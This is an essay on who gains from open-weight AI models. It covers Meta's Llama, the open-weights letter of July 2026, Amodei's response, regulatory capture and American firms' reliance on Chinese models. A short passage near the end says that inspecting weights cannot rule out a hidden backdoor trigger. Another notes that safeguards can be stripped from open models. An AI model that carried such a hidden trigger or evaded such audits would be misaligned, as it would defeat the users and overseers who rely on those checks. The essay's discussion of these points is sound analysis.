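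Mozilla blames the difficulty of running open models. Developers get them into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and those who gave up on them mostly cited practical problems such as deployment. Across the whole survey, the most common complaint was the cost of computing, which 27% mentioned. Evidently, even when the weights are free, others can still charge for much of what developers need to use them.

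### How giving away weights can pay

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West built a theory of power on this point in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which the journal Nature published in 2024. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI product needs data, labour, programming tools and computing power as well as a model.
2. A company that publishes weights makes only the model free. A few companies own most of the other things.
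3. A free model attracts more users, who then need more chips and more hosting.
4. If outsiders adopt a company's tools and standards, their improvements fit its own products, and it can hire people who already know its systems.
5. Licence terms can let the company decide who may compete with it.
6. Companies can also cite their openness when they ask governments for lighter regulation.

Widder, Whittaker and West accept that open weights let people reuse and adapt models and, to some extent, examine them. But they conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI.

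An example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. Suppose a business pays 10 cents for a batch of answers, 6 to the model's developer and 4 for computing. A free model cuts the price to 4 cents. If the business then wants three times as many answers, it pays 12 cents, all of which goes to the computing supplier. The business is better off, and the supplier's income has tripled.

Those suppliers are few. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60% of global cloud spending in 2025, although that covers much more than AI. Nvidia sold most of the chips that train and run advanced models. Smaller hosts such as Fireworks and Together compete to run open models, so customers have a choice of host but much less choice of chip.

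### Llama as a test

Meta is a useful test because it gave away its best models for several years. It first offered Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone soon leaked the weights. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, and the licence barred anyone from using Llama's outputs to improve a rival language model. Meta dropped the restriction on outputs a year later, with Llama 3.1.

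Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them cost it little revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones, and he expected Meta to save money if the industry standardised on its designs. Most of this fits the theory well, as does the licence that kept the largest rivals from using the models.

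The results fit less well. Llama had 9% of the American business market in mid-2025. At the end of that year it was still the open model large companies used most, but Meta had released no major new version since April. Tully and colleagues think Llama's stagnation contributed to the fall in open models' overall share. Giving away Llama had not tied developers outside large companies to Meta, and they were turning to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

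Llama's users could keep the models they had, but they couldn't make Meta produce a better version. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. PPC Land notes that a year later the company was promoting a different family of models, Muse Spark, to developers. Meta still publicly supports open weights and signed the July 2026 industry letter defending them. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model, so Meta can campaign for open weights and still decide case by case whether to release its own models.

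Llama therefore confirms that a company can have selfish reasons for openness, but not that openness reliably gives it control. The theory may describe Nvidia better, since Nvidia earns money whichever open model people run on its chips.

### What people can do with weights they hold

Defenders of open weights reply that this account overlooks customers' ability to stop depending on the developer. Someone who has a model's weights can move them to a cheaper host, retrain them for a particular job, and keep using them after the developer stops supporting the model. A customer of a closed model needs the company's consent to do any of these things.

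In the summer of 2026, American export controls took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*), and customers had no copy to run themselves. A government could also order an open model's developer to stop distributing it, but businesses that had already downloaded the model could keep running it, though perhaps not legally.

Leaving is harder in practice than in principle. A business that has built its software around one model must retest everything to switch to another, and one without engineers may depend on its host as heavily as it would on OpenAI. A model that isn't updated will also fall behind. If leading models keep doubling the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months, the gap would widen by a further factor of about 4.5 in a year. This might not matter for summarising customers' calls, but it would for finding flaws in software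 before an attacker did.

Open weights therefore protect customers well against a supplier that raises prices, changes its service or disappears, but much less against a shortage of computing power or a supplier that withholds its next model.

### The dispute of July 2026

People began arguing publicly about who gains from open weights after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American performance at a fraction of the cost.

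On 20 July, Axios reported that American officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. According to PPC Land's summary, they had discussed putting Chinese labs on a trade blacklist and making American companies that hosted the models liable for security breaches. Colleagues worried about harming innovation had blocked each plan, but some of them had since left. One unnamed source said that leading AI labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months.

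Four days later, a group of companies urged Washington in a letter not to restrict open weights. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Mozilla. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that the three most notable companies that didn't sign, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would gain most from a crackdown. Lichtenberg (2026) added that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

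OpenAI and Google signed the letter that weekend, but Anthropic never did. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days after publication, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The total passed 270 the next day, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or small firm use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for routine work. They say competition among developers, hosts and chip makers shares the gains more widely, and that customers avoid being locked into one supplier. They admit a developer can't recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they regard a few closed models as a danger too, because outsiders may not detect their failures, and they think defenders need models as strong as the attackers'.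 They ask the government to give researchers more computing power and to fund shared training data and testing tools.

They also defend distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a normal technique, and want targeted laws to deal with unlawful copying.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban" on them, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear, as in his January essay, was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI. He argued that such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret, so whether American businesses used Chinese open models made no difference to that risk. His second fear was misuse by criminals and terrorists, whom a ban on legitimate businesses using the models would hardly affect.

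He already favoured limits on chip sales to China, and he also proposed cracking down on industrial-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but disputed their assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, giving biology as an example.

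### What each side stands to gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute was arguing for a policy that suited them.

| Who | What they wanted | How they might benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No restrictions on open weights | More people running models means more chip sales |
| Microsoft and Amazon | The same | They rent out computers that can run anyone's model |
| Businesses that use AI, such as DoorDash | The same | Cheaper models, and a stronger position in bargaining with closed suppliers |
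| OpenAI and Google | The same, after some delay | Goodwill, though a ban would have protected their closed models |
| Anthropic | Chip controls, action on distillation and compulsory tests | Weaker Chinese competitors, and perhaps fewer powerful open models |

Shepard (2026) makes the point about Nvidia's chip sales. Widder, Whittaker and West would predict this, since Nvidia sells scarce chips and is campaigning to keep models free. That doesn't make the signatories wrong, because a customer who can choose among ten models has more freedom than one who can choose among three, even if all ten run on the same chips.

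### Do safety rules protect closed companies?

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Economists call this regulatory capture, in which a rule meant to benefit the public comes to serve the companies it covers.

Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his goal. The unnamed source who described repeated proposals for a ban did not say which laboratories made them, so the public can't compare that account with Amodei's denial. Records of companies' meetings with officials would help settle the matter, and publishing them would not help hackers or competitors.

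Compulsory testing could favour closed companies without anyone intending it. Small developers would struggle to pay for tests, but Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Open developers would face a bigger disadvantage among the strongest models. Testers could pass a dangerous closed model if its filters worked and its developer watched for misuse, but they would have to assume that someone would strip the safeguards from an open one. A closed model could therefore pass when an equally capable open model failed, leaving the most capable systems with a few companies.

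Whether that would be capture depends on whether the danger is real. The different treatment would be reasonable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since nobody can undo an open release, but hard to defend for a model that is merely good at writing software. Officials could make abuse less likely by publishing the threshold and the evidence for it, and keeping companies that would profit from a failed test out of the decision.

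Exemptions can also serve private interests. If regulators excused every open model from scrutiny, a large company could publish its weights partly to escape duties its closed competitors had to meet. Widder, Whittaker and West raised this worry two years before the letter appeared.

### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives described a different kind of dependence, on Chinese open models. Their committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use these models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the chairmen had told Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in April that the issue went beyond competition to the risk that the American economy would come to depend on such models.

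The committees found that American companies use Chinese models heavily. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another version to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, at a cost of at least $5,000 each. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the main online library of open models. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

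The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. Despite a congressional warning in 2012, small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later provided $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen think Beijing is subsidising AI models to create the same kind of reliance. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who favoured combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

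This would be capture by a foreign supplier, following the pattern the Nature paper describes. A government, instead of a technology company, would give the model away, let others build on it, and then use their reliance to get something in return.

The evidence from the companies is less alarming than the comparison with Huawei. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. A company can often replace a model by changing its software, while a carrier had to send engineers to replace Huawei equipment. Until the company replaces the model, no one in Beijing can switch off its copy.

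Cursor's case is more troubling. Anysphere presented Composer 2 as its own flagship model, and the public learned it was built on Moonshot's Kimi only after an independent developer worked it out. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) notes that Anysphere later confirmed this. Before then, Cursor's customers could not weigh the risk because they didn't know whose model they were using. Open weights let anyone inspect Kimi, but an American company then hid it inside a closed product.

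The chairmen accept open weights. They also asked whether American policy was forcing companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Their main recommendations are that the government support American open models, set a standard for tracing where models come from, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). A bill that Congress advanced in September would likewise promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

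A rule on tracing models would have helped Cursor's customers directly. A ban would reduce dependence on China but could increase dependence on the three companies that lead the American market, unless good American open models arrived first.

### What inspecting the weights could settle

An American company that holds Qwen's weights can answer some of the chairmen's questions itself. It can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, so no customer data leaves the building. It can test for political censorship or insecure code, as researchers did with DeepSeek R1, and retrain the model if it finds a problem. It could do none of this with a closed American model, so in this respect the Chinese model is less of a black box.

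But no inspection can prove that the model has no hidden trigger, as the theorems and audit games suggest. The chairmen similarly warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. An American customer could also sue an American supplier more easily than one in Beijing, which may matter more than access to the weights if something goes wrong.

Users have to look at contracts, accounts and official orders to learn whether the developer will release another version, on what terms, and what its government will ask of it. The weights don't contain this information either.

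### The market without open weights

None of these figures shows how the market would look if nobody published weights. Suppose closed companies charge $6 for work that they would charge $10 for if they had no open competitors. They might keep nearly all the business either way. Someone who looked only at market shares would conclude that open weights had made no difference, even though customers were saving 40%.

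Open weights can also easily get too much credit. Better chips and more efficient methods would have made AI cheaper anyway, and closed companies also compete with one another. Open models lost ground with American businesses when Llama stagnated, but closed models were also improving quickly then, and the survey doesn't show how much each contributed.

Open and closed models also depend on each other. Amodei says that distillation has helped Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier. If so, part of what looks like independent competition relies on closed models' answers, and might weaken if the developers of those models stopped the copying.

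Sudden price changes are a better test of whether open weights spread control than yearly market shares are. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for model output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase that Mozilla found among open models. Other hosts can offer any DeepSeek model whose weights they hold. If those hosts kept their prices down and customers switched to them, open weights let those customers avoid the increase. If the other hosts also raised their prices, the reason may have been the cost of computing, which free weights do not reduce.
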